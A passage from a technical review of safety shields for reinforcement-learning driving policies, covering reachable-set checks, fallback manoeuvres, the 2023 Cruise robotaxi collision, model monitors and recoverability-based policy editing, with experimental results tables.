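2. A planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds for each manoeuvre, with various durations and final speeds, and discards those that the car could not physically drive.
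3. The layer appends full braking to the end of the trajectory.
4. It tests whether the area that the car would cover overlaps any reachable set.
5. It removes every manoeuvre that fails from the learner's options, which is called *action masking*, and the learner chooses among the rest.

If no manoeuvre passes, a verified cruise control takes over and keeps the car in its lane.

Suppose the car is driving at 30 m/s, 80 m behind a truck doing 22 m/s, and every vehicle in the model can brake at up to 11.5 m/s². In the worst case, the truck brakes immediately and stops after 21 m, at a point 101 m ahead of the car's present position. If the car holds 30 m/s throughout its 2.7-second plan, it covers 81 m without reaching the truck. But it would need another 39 m to stop and would hit the truck, so the plan fails. If the car slows down at 2.5 m/s² during the plan, it covers 72 m and then needs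 23.5 m to stop. It would stop more than 5 m short of the truck, so this plan passes.

Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested the learner on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. In each scene of about 12.5 seconds, they replaced one vehicle with the learner, whose goal was to reach that vehicle's final position. They tried two kinds of neural network, one with a memory of earlier observations and one without.

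| Network | Safety layer | Collisions in test | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | no | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Without memory | no | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| With memory | yes | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Without memory | yes | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The shielded learners caused no collisions during training either. The researchers left out collisions that other vehicles caused, for example by hitting the learner from behind. The recorded vehicles follow their original tracks and can't brake for a car that drives differently from the one it replaced, so some of these collisions would not happen in real traffic.

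The safety layer made the average training step about 49 times as long, at 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112 seconds. The shielded learners needed one million steps instead of three million, so their training took about 16 times as long overall.

Krasowski and colleagues also removed the layer from the drivers that had trained with it. These drivers then crashed in 23% and 27% of the test scenes, because they had never experienced a dangerous situation. When the researchers added the layer to the drivers that had trained without it, they caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of the scenes, as often as the best driver trained with the layer. A developer with a good simulator can therefore train without the layer and add it before the car goes on the road.

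### Junctions

Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, extended the method to town traffic. Every 0.4 seconds the learner picks a lane, a direction at the next junction and one of seven accelerations, which gives 63 combinations. Within a lane, the safety layer checks that the car stays in an *invariably safe braking set*, which contains the positions and speeds from which braking is enough to avoid the vehicle ahead. At a junction, the layer finds the *conflict zones*, where the car's path crosses a lane that another vehicle can use, and checks that the car will have left each zone before the earliest moment the other vehicle could reach it.

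Every plan that passes includes a fallback manoeuvre, in which the car either brakes to a standstill or accelerates until it has cleared the junction and then brakes. If no plan passes at the next step, the car carries out the fallback from the previous plan, which the layer has already verified. A car that starts with a verified fallback therefore always has one, as long as the other vehicles stay within the model.

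The tests used recordings from three junctions in Aachen. Each cell gives the collision rate, then the share of test scenes in which the car reached its goal.

| Junction | No safety check | Lane check only | Junction check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 4.1%, 65.9% | 1.9%, 75.8% | 4.5%, 43.3% | 0.0%, 29.9% |
| Frankenburg | 7.2%, 44.4% | 4.6%, 54.6% | 4.9%, 30.4% | 0.0%, 25.3% |
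| Heckstraße | 1.4%, 75.0% | 2.4%, 71.2% | 2.4%, 51.7% | 0.0%, 28.8% |

Only the two checks together prevented all collisions caused by the car. The researchers write that the lane check alone also helps the car reach its goal, because the learner has fewer and safer actions to explore. In the test scenes, it did so at two of the three junctions. At the third, Heckstraße, the car with only the lane check reached its goal less often and crashed more often than the car with no check.

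With both checks, the car reached its goal in fewer than a third of the scenes. In the others it didn't necessarily do anything dangerous, since it may have been waiting when the recording ended, but the recorded driver reached the goal in that time. The researchers left out a fourth junction, at Neuköllner Strasse, because the shielded car mostly stood still there. They also left out pedestrians and cyclists, and assumed the car could see every vehicle.

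The researchers attribute the low goal rates mainly to cautious parameter settings, which the guarantee needs under their assumptions. The safety layer also doesn't account for traffic signs and lights, which can make the car wait unnecessarily. Suppose another car is approaching a yield sign at 8 m/s, 20 m before the conflict zone. The model allows it to accelerate at 8 m/s², so it could reach the zone in 1.45 seconds. The automated car is also travelling at 8 m/s and needs 18.5 m to clear the zone. Even if it accelerates at 8 m/s² after the first 0.4 seconds, this takes 1.6 seconds, so it has to wait even though the other driver is required to yield. If the prediction included the duty to yield, the automated car could go first, but the guarantee would no longer cover a driver who ignores the sign. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that adding traffic rules could make the car less cautious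 at crowded junctions.

### Correcting the learner's trajectory

A list of manoeuvres limits what the learner can do, since the best response may be an acceleration that isn't on the list. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, let the learner propose a continuous sequence of accelerations and steering movements. Their safety layer, a post-shield, replaces the proposal with the closest trajectory it can prove safe.

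To find this trajectory, the layer computes the reachable sets of the other vehicles for the next two seconds and removes them from the space that the car could reach. This leaves one or more *driving corridors*. The layer then solves two optimization problems, one for the car's motion along the road and one for its motion across it. In both, the car has to stay inside a corridor and end in a state from which it can remain safe indefinitely.

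Wang and Althoff tested the layer without any learned skill by having a simulated car propose random actions in 2,816 motorway scenes of 40 seconds each. The car never caused a collision or left the road.

| How the run ended | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| No safe plan along the road at the start | 16.5% |
| No safe plan across the road at the start | 1.1% |
| Another vehicle caused a collision | 11.5% |
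| Car reached its goal | 23.8% |
| Time ran out | 47.1% |

In about one scene in six, the layer found no safe plan even at the start, although these were ordinary positions of human drivers on German motorways. Some of these drivers were probably following too closely. The layer also simplifies the set of safe end states, so it can miss a safe plan that exists. Before training, Wang and Althoff removed the scenes with no safe plan along the road, but a car on a real motorway may end up in such a state after another driver cuts in.

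In the remaining scenes, the shielded learner never caused a collision or drove off the road during training, and it learned much faster than an unshielded one. The unshielded learner crashed or left the road in almost every run during the first third of its training.

The layer took 473 milliseconds per step on average, including 185 to predict the other vehicles. The car is supposed to replan every 400 milliseconds, so this version is too slow for the road. When a result is late, the car can safely keep following its last verified plan, but it reacts later to new openings in the traffic. Wang and Althoff expect a version written entirely in C++ to be faster. Pek sets a stricter standard and describes earlier methods as too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second, or every 50 milliseconds.

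The computing time also varies with the number of nearby vehicles. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore start with a coarse model that quickly gives a cautious answer, then refine the model if time remains. If time runs out, the car may reject a safe plan, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

### Choosing among the safe actions

A shield that checks only whether an action is safe may replace an unsafe action with one that is safe but useless. If a delivery van is blocking the lane, for example, stopping behind it is safe at every step, but the car may never get past. One remedy is to choose the replacement using the learner's own value estimates. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces a forbidden action with the permitted one that has the highest $Q$ value.

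These values can be misleading if the learner trained without the van. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recalculate them on the spot. Their shield checks whether the learner's policy stays safe for the next $N$ steps. If not, it copies the $Q$ values of the nearby states and simulates moves from these states with the shield switched on. It updates the copy with the simulated rewards, leaving the original $Q$ values unchanged, and the learner then chooses according to the copy. A simulated route that ends in front of an obstacle loses value, so a detour can become the better choice.

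They tested this in small grid worlds. In one, new obstacles blocked the route the learner had practised. A learner without a shield ran into them, and a shield that could only stop left the learner stuck for good. With $N=1$, the new shield found a way round. Its routes from various starting cells were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible, partly because the learner still made occasional random moves. Looking two steps ahead reduced the excess to 5% but raised computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step.

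In another grid world, a gate stayed closed until the third step. The shield that could only stop did best, because it waited at the gate, which soon opened. Jin and colleagues point out that the detour would have been faster if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later.

The shield's safety proof relies on a model of how obstacles move, and the best route can be known for certain only if they stand still. An obstacle that can move one cell per step may be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. On a road, where other road users move, comparing the later consequences of safe actions would require the same predictions that already use much of the computing time in Wang and Althoff's method.

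### When no proposal passes

All these methods need a fallback for when no proposed manoeuvre passes. On a motorway, Krasowski and colleagues use the verified cruise control, which can safely follow the car ahead indefinitely. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model suggests manoeuvres and a verifier checks them, gives the same kind of cruise control as an example of a safe end state. In town, the car brakes or clears the junction. With a probabilistic shield, it takes the least risky action.

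When no manoeuvre passes, Wang and Althoff's car first continues with its last verified plan. If that plan runs out, the car brakes fully if it has lost its safe distance to the vehicle ahead, or accelerates fully if it has lost its safe distance to the vehicle behind. Their proof doesn't cover this emergency response, which is only meant to reduce the harm after someone else has broken the rules. Returning to verified conditions after such a disturbance is a separate problem.

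Most of these fallbacks rely on the assumption that a stopped car is safe. This simplifies proofs, because a stationary car can't run into anything, but something could still run into it, depending on where it stops and who is behind it.

In the earlier example, with both vehicles doing 25 m/s, a truck 15 m behind an automated car hit it when the car braked at 8 m/s². If the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the gap never falls below 5 m, but the car's stopping distance doubles from 39 to 78 m. A layer that always appends full braking therefore relies on the driver behind keeping a sufficient distance. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) also requires the car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind where possible, and otherwise only to avoid touching it.

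A car that brakes at a junction may stop in someone else's path. Suppose a car 4.5 m long is crossing a junction 12 m wide at 8 m/s, and its front is halfway across. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 4 m, with the whole car inside the junction. If it instead accelerates at a moderate 3 m/s², it clears the junction in 1.1 seconds. In their review of earlier work, Wang and Althoff say that one method does not guarantee safety because it assumes braking is always safe at junctions. Bouton and colleagues made the same assumption for their left turn.

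The urban safety layer also makes an assumption when it checks whether the car can clear the junction. It assumes that the car can accelerate at 8 m/s², which would take it from standstill to 100 km/h in 3.5 seconds. Suppose the same car is crossing at 2 m/s, and a crossing vehicle could arrive in 1.5 seconds. At the assumed acceleration, the car clears the junction in 1.4 seconds, so the fallback passes. An ordinary car that accelerates at 3 m/s² needs 2.1 seconds, so it would still be in the way when the other vehicle could arrive.

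### The San Francisco collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi caused serious injuries with a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and did not use a verified controller of the kind described here.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent. The law firm's clients include both Cruise and GM (Smith, 2024). A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s) and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

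About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s). It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car in response. The software never recognized that someone was under the car.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), whether the software pulled the car over or kept it in place after a collision depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software mistook this collision for a side impact and chose to pull over. Koopman adds that a mapping error contributed. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have stayed put in this collision. The company estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once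 every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary test driving to reveal reliably.

The pull-over was meant to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable, stopped state. Koopman objects that the risk in this state need not be minimal. For the pedestrian, the car's first stop was much safer than the manoeuvre that followed. On a motorway at night, staying in the lane could be more dangerous than pulling over. Neither response is safe everywhere, and a rule can choose reliably between them only if the car has accurate information about what has just happened.

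A proof would have had the same weakness if its model had no state for a person under the car. Reachable sets could have helped only if the software had kept track of the pedestrian after it could no longer detect her. The car last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact, about 2.1 seconds before it set off again. At a walking speed of 2 m/s, her reachable set would have had a radius of more than 4 m by the time the car set off again. A safety layer that kept this set until the sensors showed the space was empty would have prevented the car from moving.

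The same difference in prediction also matters before the impact. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it had predicted, using a learned model, that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but oncoming traffic then blocked her and she stopped in the next lane. Koopman points out that she could have run back. A set-based prediction would have included that possibility.

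The US road safety agency closed its investigation in January 2025, after the recall and after Cruise stopped operating. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of these caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. The recall addressed only what the car did after a collision.

### Is worst-case prediction too timid?

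A car that always allows for a pedestrian turning back would slow down for many people who have just crossed its lane. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that the shielded car in their motorway study is also more cautious than human drivers in dense traffic, because the reachable sets leave it little free space.

These sets grow quickly. If another vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to $a$, its possible position after $t$ seconds spreads by $\tfrac12at^2$ in each direction. With $a=11.5$ m/s², that is 0.9 m after 0.4 seconds, 23 m after 2 seconds and 42 m after 2.7 seconds. Rules against speeding and reversing rule out part of this range, but the car still has to avoid far more space during a long plan than during a short one.

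Shielding may have little effect on speed where traffic flows freely. In the 2020 motorway tests, the shielded drivers averaged almost the same speed as the human drivers they replaced. Unlike the human drivers, they never broke the safe distance to the car ahead. However, the similar speeds don't account for the scenes in which the shielded drivers missed their goal.

Another approach, Wang's safety layer, looks only one short time step ahead and changes the learner's acceleration and steering as little as possible. Wang tested it on the motorway recordings and in the traffic simulator SUMO, where the other vehicles react to the car. Wang penalised one of the shielded drivers during training whenever the layer had to correct it.

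| Driver | Recordings: collisions | Recordings: goal reached | SUMO: collisions | SUMO: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 3.07% | 83.4% | 0.89% | 88.0% |
| Safety layer | 0% | 93.2% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Safety layer and penalty | 0% | 88.1% | 0% | 82.4% |

On the recordings, the layer helped the car reach its goal. Among vehicles that react, it reduced the goal rate by 19 percentage points. The penalty recovered most of that loss, leaving the goal rate 5.6 points lower than without the layer, but the layer prevented a collision in almost 1% of trips. The penalty also made the driver less dependent on the layer. When Wang removed the layer, the driver trained without the penalty crashed in 29% of the recorded scenes, compared with 4% for the driver trained with the penalty.

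Part of this success may come from a weaker safety limit. Wang's formula for the safe distance assumes that both cars can brake equally hard and that the following car reacts instantly, so at equal speeds the required gap is zero. Wang and Althoff later tested the same method with longer plans, and the share of unsafe runs rose with the length of the plan, whereas it stayed at zero with reachable sets.

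Other researchers keep the worst case but remove possibilities that can't occur. In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff account for vehicles' influence on one another. In an earlier prediction, a following car could occupy space that the vehicle in front would block.

Hidden road users need similar treatment. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) includes people and vehicles that the sensors can't see but that might be there. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* uses what the car saw a moment earlier to avoid assuming the worst behind every obstacle. Suppose the 3 m of pavement nearest the edge of a parked van were empty when the car lost sight of them half a second ago. A pedestrian walking at up to 2 m/s can have come at most 1 m closer since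 then, so nobody can be within 2 m of the edge. Anyone behind the van needs at least another second to step out, and in that time a car doing 10 m/s travels 10 m.

*SanDRA* rules out collisions by considering every position that the car ahead could occupy, but it checks the legal safe distance using only that car's most likely movement. If this forecast is wrong, the self-driving car may follow too closely for a while, but the collision check still holds.

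The remaining option is to assume smaller limits on what others can do. Suppose an automated car wants to move into the left lane, where another car is 20 m behind it at the same speed. The lane change takes 2 seconds. If the model's limit on acceleration is 11.5 m/s², the other car can gain 23 m in that time, so the layer forbids the lane change. With a limit of 4 m/s², which is closer to what an ordinary car can do at motorway speed, the other car gains at most 8 m, and the two cars would not touch.

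Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the limits are set too low, real drivers will exceed them and the car becomes unsafe. They recommend checking the limits against recorded movements. This check can reveal that a limit is too low, but it can't guarantee that no driver will ever exceed it.

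## When the road stops matching the model

Sooner or later, a driver will exceed the limits in the model, or the car will meet a situation the learner never practised. Only the first takes the car outside the proof. A car that is already too close to the vehicle ahead can also be unprotected, even if everyone moves as the model assumes.

### Unfamiliar, forbidden or already too close

Fulton and Platzer's cruise control model shows the difference. It assumes that the leader keeps a constant speed. Suppose a follower is closing in on the leader at 5 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and chooses an action every half second. At this closing speed, the safe set contains every gap of at least 2.5 m.

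The leader might be a trailer stacked with hay bales, which the learner never encountered in training. The model contains only the gap and the relative speed, so the proof still applies. As long as the sensors measure the gap correctly, every permitted action is as safe as before. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the learner will choose well among those actions. Its value estimates may be useless here, and it may brake for no reason until it loses the leader.

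Now suppose an ordinary leader, 20 m ahead, brakes at 3 m/s² while the follower brakes fully. After half a second, the equations predict a gap of 18.1 m and a closing speed of 2.5 m/s, but the real values are 17.75 m and 4 m/s. The proof does not cover what happens during this departure from the model. The follower is still in the safe set, because a closing speed of 4 m/s requires a gap of only 1.6 m. If the leader then returns to a steady speed, the guarantee applies again, because the proof holds from any starting state in the safe set.

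A car can be outside the safe set even when the road matches the model. Suppose the driver switches on the cruise control 2 m behind the leader while closing in at 5 m/s. The follower brakes fully and both cars move exactly as the equations predict, but they still collide at 2.2 m/s. The guarantee never applied, because it requires the car to start in the safe set.

A single event can cause several of these problems. When another car cuts in and shortens the gap from 20 m to 2 m, the gap changes in a way the equations don't allow, and the follower ends up outside the safe set. More practice with such scenes would not help the learner at that point, since even full braking comes too late.

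### Learned drivers in unfamiliar scenes

Without a shield, an unfamiliar scene can be dangerous even if it is simple. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured this effect in the driving simulator CARLA, using 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Seven learned drivers were tested, trained mainly from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement, and their success rate fell by 22.8% on average on the routes with something new. The table shows the four best, along with a driver that follows hand-written rules.

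| Driver | Information it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Hand-written rules | Exact positions from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

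The rules had an advantage, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended them to handle the new scenes.

The learned drivers' scores fell most when a scene called for behavior they had rarely seen, such as stopping and waiting because trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road. PlanT 2.0's score on the blocked roads fell by 69.5%, even though it received the exact position of every obstacle. It had apparently learned to react to particular patterns. At a construction site, its score dropped from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign.

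A blocked road is an easy case for a shield, because the stopping distance is the same whatever is in the way. A shield given the same positions as PlanT 2.0 could have made the car brake in time.

Drivers that rely on cameras are harder to protect. In one test, a wall, usually printed with a life-size photograph of a road, blocked the way, and the scores of all four drivers fell to zero. In another, the laser scanner of TransFuser++ clearly registered an unfamiliar obstacle, but the network marked no object there. A shield that takes its list of obstacles from such a network would let the car drive on, because it would apply correct equations of motion to the wrong state.

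In the familiar version of one test, an emergency vehicle takes the self-driving car's right of way. When an ordinary car broke the traffic rule by doing the same, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions. This would depart from a shield's model in which ordinary drivers always yield, so the shield's proof would not cover it.

Drivers trained by reinforcement learning have similar difficulties. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such drivers in simulation on 400 recorded scenes from the Waymo dataset, then tested them on 100 other Waymo scenes and 83 scenes from a second dataset, nuScenes. A driver trained on the recorded traffic alone succeeded in 79.6% of the Waymo test scenes but 65.5% of the nuScenes scenes. Its crash rate was 18.2% on Waymo and 22.2% on nuScenes.

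Ye and colleagues then used an evolutionary search to find a better sequence of training scenes, which emphasized a different skill at each stage. This raised the success rates to 85.4% and 69.2%. Collisions fell to 13.2% on Waymo but hardly changed on nuScenes, at 21.9%. The search had used 50 other nuScenes scenes to compare training sequences, so the nuScenes test was not entirely new to the method.

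Performance does not drop sharply in every test. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that several pretrained drivers did about as well in unseen scenes as in those used for training, although two other methods did much worse. The results may differ partly because the tests count different things as unfamiliar. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, trains on city streets in Parma and tests on motorways and other parts of the map not used in training. Fail2Drive instead changes what happens on a given stretch of road, and a driver that copes with a new street may still fail when an ordinary one requires a new response.

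### The model monitor

An unfamiliar scene need not show up in the equations, but many departures from the model do. In Justified Speculative Control, the model monitor looks for them after every round. It takes the old gap $r$ and relative speed $v$, the action $a$, the elapsed time $t$, and the new measurements $r^+$ and $v^+$. For cruise control, the check passes if $a$ was a permitted action and

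$$0\le t\le T,\qquad v^+=v+at,\qquad r^+=r+vt+\tfrac12at^2.$$

When the leader braked at 3 m/s², the equations predicted a relative speed of −2.5 m/s and the car measured −4 m/s, so the check would fail. (In practice it needs some tolerance, since no sensor is exact.)

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, prove that if a trip began in a state that satisfies the initial condition of the model's safety proof, and every check since then has passed, the car has kept the safety limit at each check. This connects the proof about the model to a particular trip. They list several reasons a check may fail, including faulty parts, disturbed brakes or steering, and unrealistic assumptions about other road users.

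The monitor can only detect a departure after it has happened, which may be too late. Suppose the follower is closing in at 5 m/s from the smallest permitted gap, 6.35 m. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² and the leader brakes at 3 m/s² for the half second until the monitor's next check, the gap shrinks to 3.2 m and the closing speed rises to 7.5 m/s. Even if the leader stops braking at that moment, the follower needs 5.6 m to match its speed, so it hits the leader at 4.9 m/s.

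A larger gap would have prevented this crash. To allow for one round in which the leader brakes at 3 m/s², the follower needs a gap of at least 8.75 m before it accelerates. Mitsch and Platzer point out that such a margin can be calculated only if there is a limit on how far the real motion can deviate from the model.

The monitor also checks only the quantities in the model. The cruise control model doesn't include traffic behind the car, so a truck approaching from the rear won't trigger the monitor at any speed.

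If the model is probabilistic, a departure from it may not be visible in any single movement. In Bouton and colleagues' model, a pedestrian walks fast a third of the time. If a real pedestrian walked fast half the time, the model would still allow every step, and the difference would appear only in the totals. For 100 independent steps, the model predicts about 33 fast ones, with a standard deviation of about 5, but the car would observe about 50.

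### Free the learner or brake?

When the monitor detects a mismatch, Justified Speculative Control lifts its restrictions. In state $s_i$, the learner may choose action $u_i$ if

$$\text{CM}(u_i,s_i)\;\vee\;\neg\,\text{MM}(s_{i-1},u_{i-1},s_i).$$

Here CM is the controller monitor and MM is the model monitor. The action must either be permitted or follow a movement that did not fit the model.

Fulton and Platzer argue that a model's restrictions are no longer justified when the model is false. The restrictions can even do harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car is driving at 5 m/s on ice, 6 m from a stationary queue, and the controller permits only full braking. Full braking locks the wheels and slows the car by 2 m/s², so it reaches the queue at 1 m/s. Gentler braking would keep the wheels turning and slow the car by 2.5 m/s², so it would stop after 5 m. Allowing only full braking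 therefore causes a collision that the learner could have avoided.

But the learner must already have learned that gentle braking works better on ice, and it may never have driven on ice. The learner loses its protection just when its experience is least reliable. In the earlier example, with a gap of 3.2 m and a closing speed of 7.5 m/s, the learner is free to accelerate again. If it did, it would hit the leader at 8.3 m/s instead of 4.9 m/s.

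The learner can also stay unrestricted after the disturbance ends. As Fulton and Platzer describe it, the full model monitor checks both whether the last action was permitted and whether the motion fits the equations. If the unrestricted learner chooses a forbidden action, the next check fails even if the equations are correct again. The learner remains unrestricted until it happens to choose a permitted action.

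The safety theorem does not cover this phase, because it assumes that the model is accurate, in which case the monitor never fails. In their review, Fulton and Platzer call the lifting of restrictions a "best-effort attempt". *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) states that neither this method nor the others it discusses give a formal guarantee once the modelling assumptions fail. Its own remedy is to verify several models in advance.

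Mitsch and Platzer had earlier proposed the opposite response. When a check fails, their system immediately carries out a verified fail-safe action, such as full braking. This is better when the leader brakes unexpectedly but worse in the ice example. It does not restore the guarantee by itself either, because the action was verified in the model that has just failed. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety only if the deviation is bounded. Otherwise, they describe the action as the earliest possible attempt to reduce the risk.

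Another option is to correct the assumptions and build a new shield. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action obeys both rules.

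Their program then pauses the learner and weakens the assumption to fit what has happened. If no shield can enforce all the rules under the new assumption, the program also weakens a rule. The learner continues with a new shield and a new guarantee, though the guarantee may be for a weaker rule. In tests on the pump and on the arcade game Seaquest, the learners obeyed the specification and earned close to the best possible reward. A car would be harder to pause. At 30 m/s it travels 30 m for every second the program takes, so it would need a fallback manoeuvre until the new shield is ready.

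### The disturbance experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested the unrestricted phase by disturbing their cruise control simulator. The follower had a 5% probability of jumping 2 units closer to the leader, which the equations don't allow. They again ran each finished policy from 12,848 starting states.

| Learner | Training steps | Crash | Fell behind | Steady following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified Speculative Control | 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 |
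| Justified Speculative Control | 10,000 | 7 | 12,502 | 339 |
| Justified Speculative Control | 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,000 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10,000 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 100,000 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

With Justified Speculative Control, only 3 to 7 starts led the follower to crash, compared with more than 10,500 for the ordinary learner. Fulton and Platzer attribute the few remaining crashes to the simulated faults.

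The results are weak evidence on whether lifting the restrictions helps. The ordinary learner had crashed from almost as many starts without any disturbance, so most of the difference probably comes from the restrictions that apply while the model fits. A more informative comparison would have included a learner that keeps its restrictions after a mismatch, or one that brakes instead.

The safe set may explain why the jumps caused so few crashes. Each jump reduces the margin between the gap and the braking distance by 2 units, so a follower with a margin of more than 2 units stays in the safe set. The constrained learner also fell behind its leader from at least 96% of the starts, which left it plenty of room.

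In a further experiment, Fulton and Platzer replaced the monitor's yes-or-no output with a number measuring how far the observed movement was from the model, and rewarded the unrestricted learner for reducing that number. The table shows how many starts ended in a crash.

| Disturbance rate | Original method | With reward for returning to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
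| 50% | 41 | 34 |

There were slightly fewer crashes with the reward at every rate, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the crashes are independent rare events, the difference of 7 between 41 and 34 has a standard deviation of almost 9. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary.

The reward also has a weakness in principle, because a car can fit the model perfectly and still be about to crash. The follower that starts 2 m behind its leader, closing at 5 m/s, fits the equations until it crashes. A car that has left the safe set needs to return to it, and returning to the model does not ensure that.

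### Returning to states the driver can handle

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, use safe states as the target. Their method takes a finished driving policy and corrects its actions only where the correction can bring the car back to states that the policy handles safely. It relies on two sets:

- The *feasible set* contains the states from which the original policy stays safe forever without help.
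- The *recoverable set* contains the states outside the feasible set from which a corrected policy can return to it safely in a finite time.

The feasible set depends on what the policy actually does, unlike a safe set, which depends only on what the car could do. Suppose a policy always brakes at 2 m/s² for a stationary queue, but the car can brake at 6 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car takes 100 m to stop under the policy and 33 m under full braking. It is in the feasible set if the queue is at least 100 m away, and in the recoverable set if the queue is between 33 and 100 m away. If the queue is closer than 33 m, no correction can prevent the crash.

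If the queue is 60 m away, the correction brakes fully for 1.2 seconds and slows the car to 12.6 m/s. The remaining 40 m are just enough for the policy's own gentle braking, so the correction ends and the policy takes over again.

A *gate* switches the correction on and off. The edited policy is

$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the original policy, $\delta$ is a learned correction and $g$ is the gate, which is either 0 or 1. The gate opens when the car is in the recoverable set and closes when the car is back in the feasible set. While it is closed, the car drives exactly as before. The gate responds to the car's present state, not to the way it got there, so the method doesn't need a model monitor.

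To find the feasible set, Guan and Li start with every state that is not yet a collision or off the road. They then repeatedly remove the states from which the policy's next step leads out of the remaining set. For the recoverable set, they compute a score $G$, which is 1 in the feasible set and 0 in unsafe states. Everywhere else,

$$G(s)=\beta\max_a G(f(s,a)),$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state and $\beta$ is slightly below 1. A state from which the fastest return takes $n$ steps has the score $\beta^n$. With $\beta=0.99$, for example, a state 12 steps away scores about 0.89. A score of 0 means that the car cannot return.

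The method does not help in some states that are still safe. In a simple example with a motorway, a slip road and a construction zone, Guan and Li found states on the slip road from which some policy could keep the car safe forever, but no correction could return it to the original policy's feasible set. The method does not intervene in these states, whereas a shield could still permit the actions that keep the car safe.

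### The theorem and the neural networks

Guan and Li prove that the edited policy keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves the car in one of the two sets. The proof assumes that the next state depends only on the current state, the action and the disturbance, and that the gate uses the exact sets.

A disturbance counts as recoverable exactly when the car can recover from it, so the condition on disturbances is less informative than it may appear. The theorem does guarantee that the method will recover whenever recovery is possible. But to find out whether the car can cope with a leader that brakes at 8 m/s², or with a patch of ice, a developer would have to compute the sets and check where these disturbances put the car.

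Guan and Li can't compute the exact sets for real traffic, so they estimate them with neural networks. They train the feasibility network on simulated drives. If a drive ends without an incident, all its states count as feasible; otherwise, every state before the incident counts as infeasible. A state labeled feasible was therefore safe only until the end of the simulation, not necessarily forever. The gate opens when the feasibility estimate is below 0.3 and the recoverability estimate is at least 0.1, and it closes when the feasibility estimate rises above 0.9. No proof connects these thresholds to the true sets, so the theorem does not cover the driver they tested.

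The test used 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving that includes a simulator. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. For comparison, Guan and Li also retrained the whole policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training data.

| Driver | Unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Safe scenarios kept safe (of 1,464) | Unsafe scenarios in total |
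|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | – | 1,464 | 244 |
| Edited policy | 117 | 1,451 | 140 |
| Fully retrained policy | 111 | 871 | 726 |

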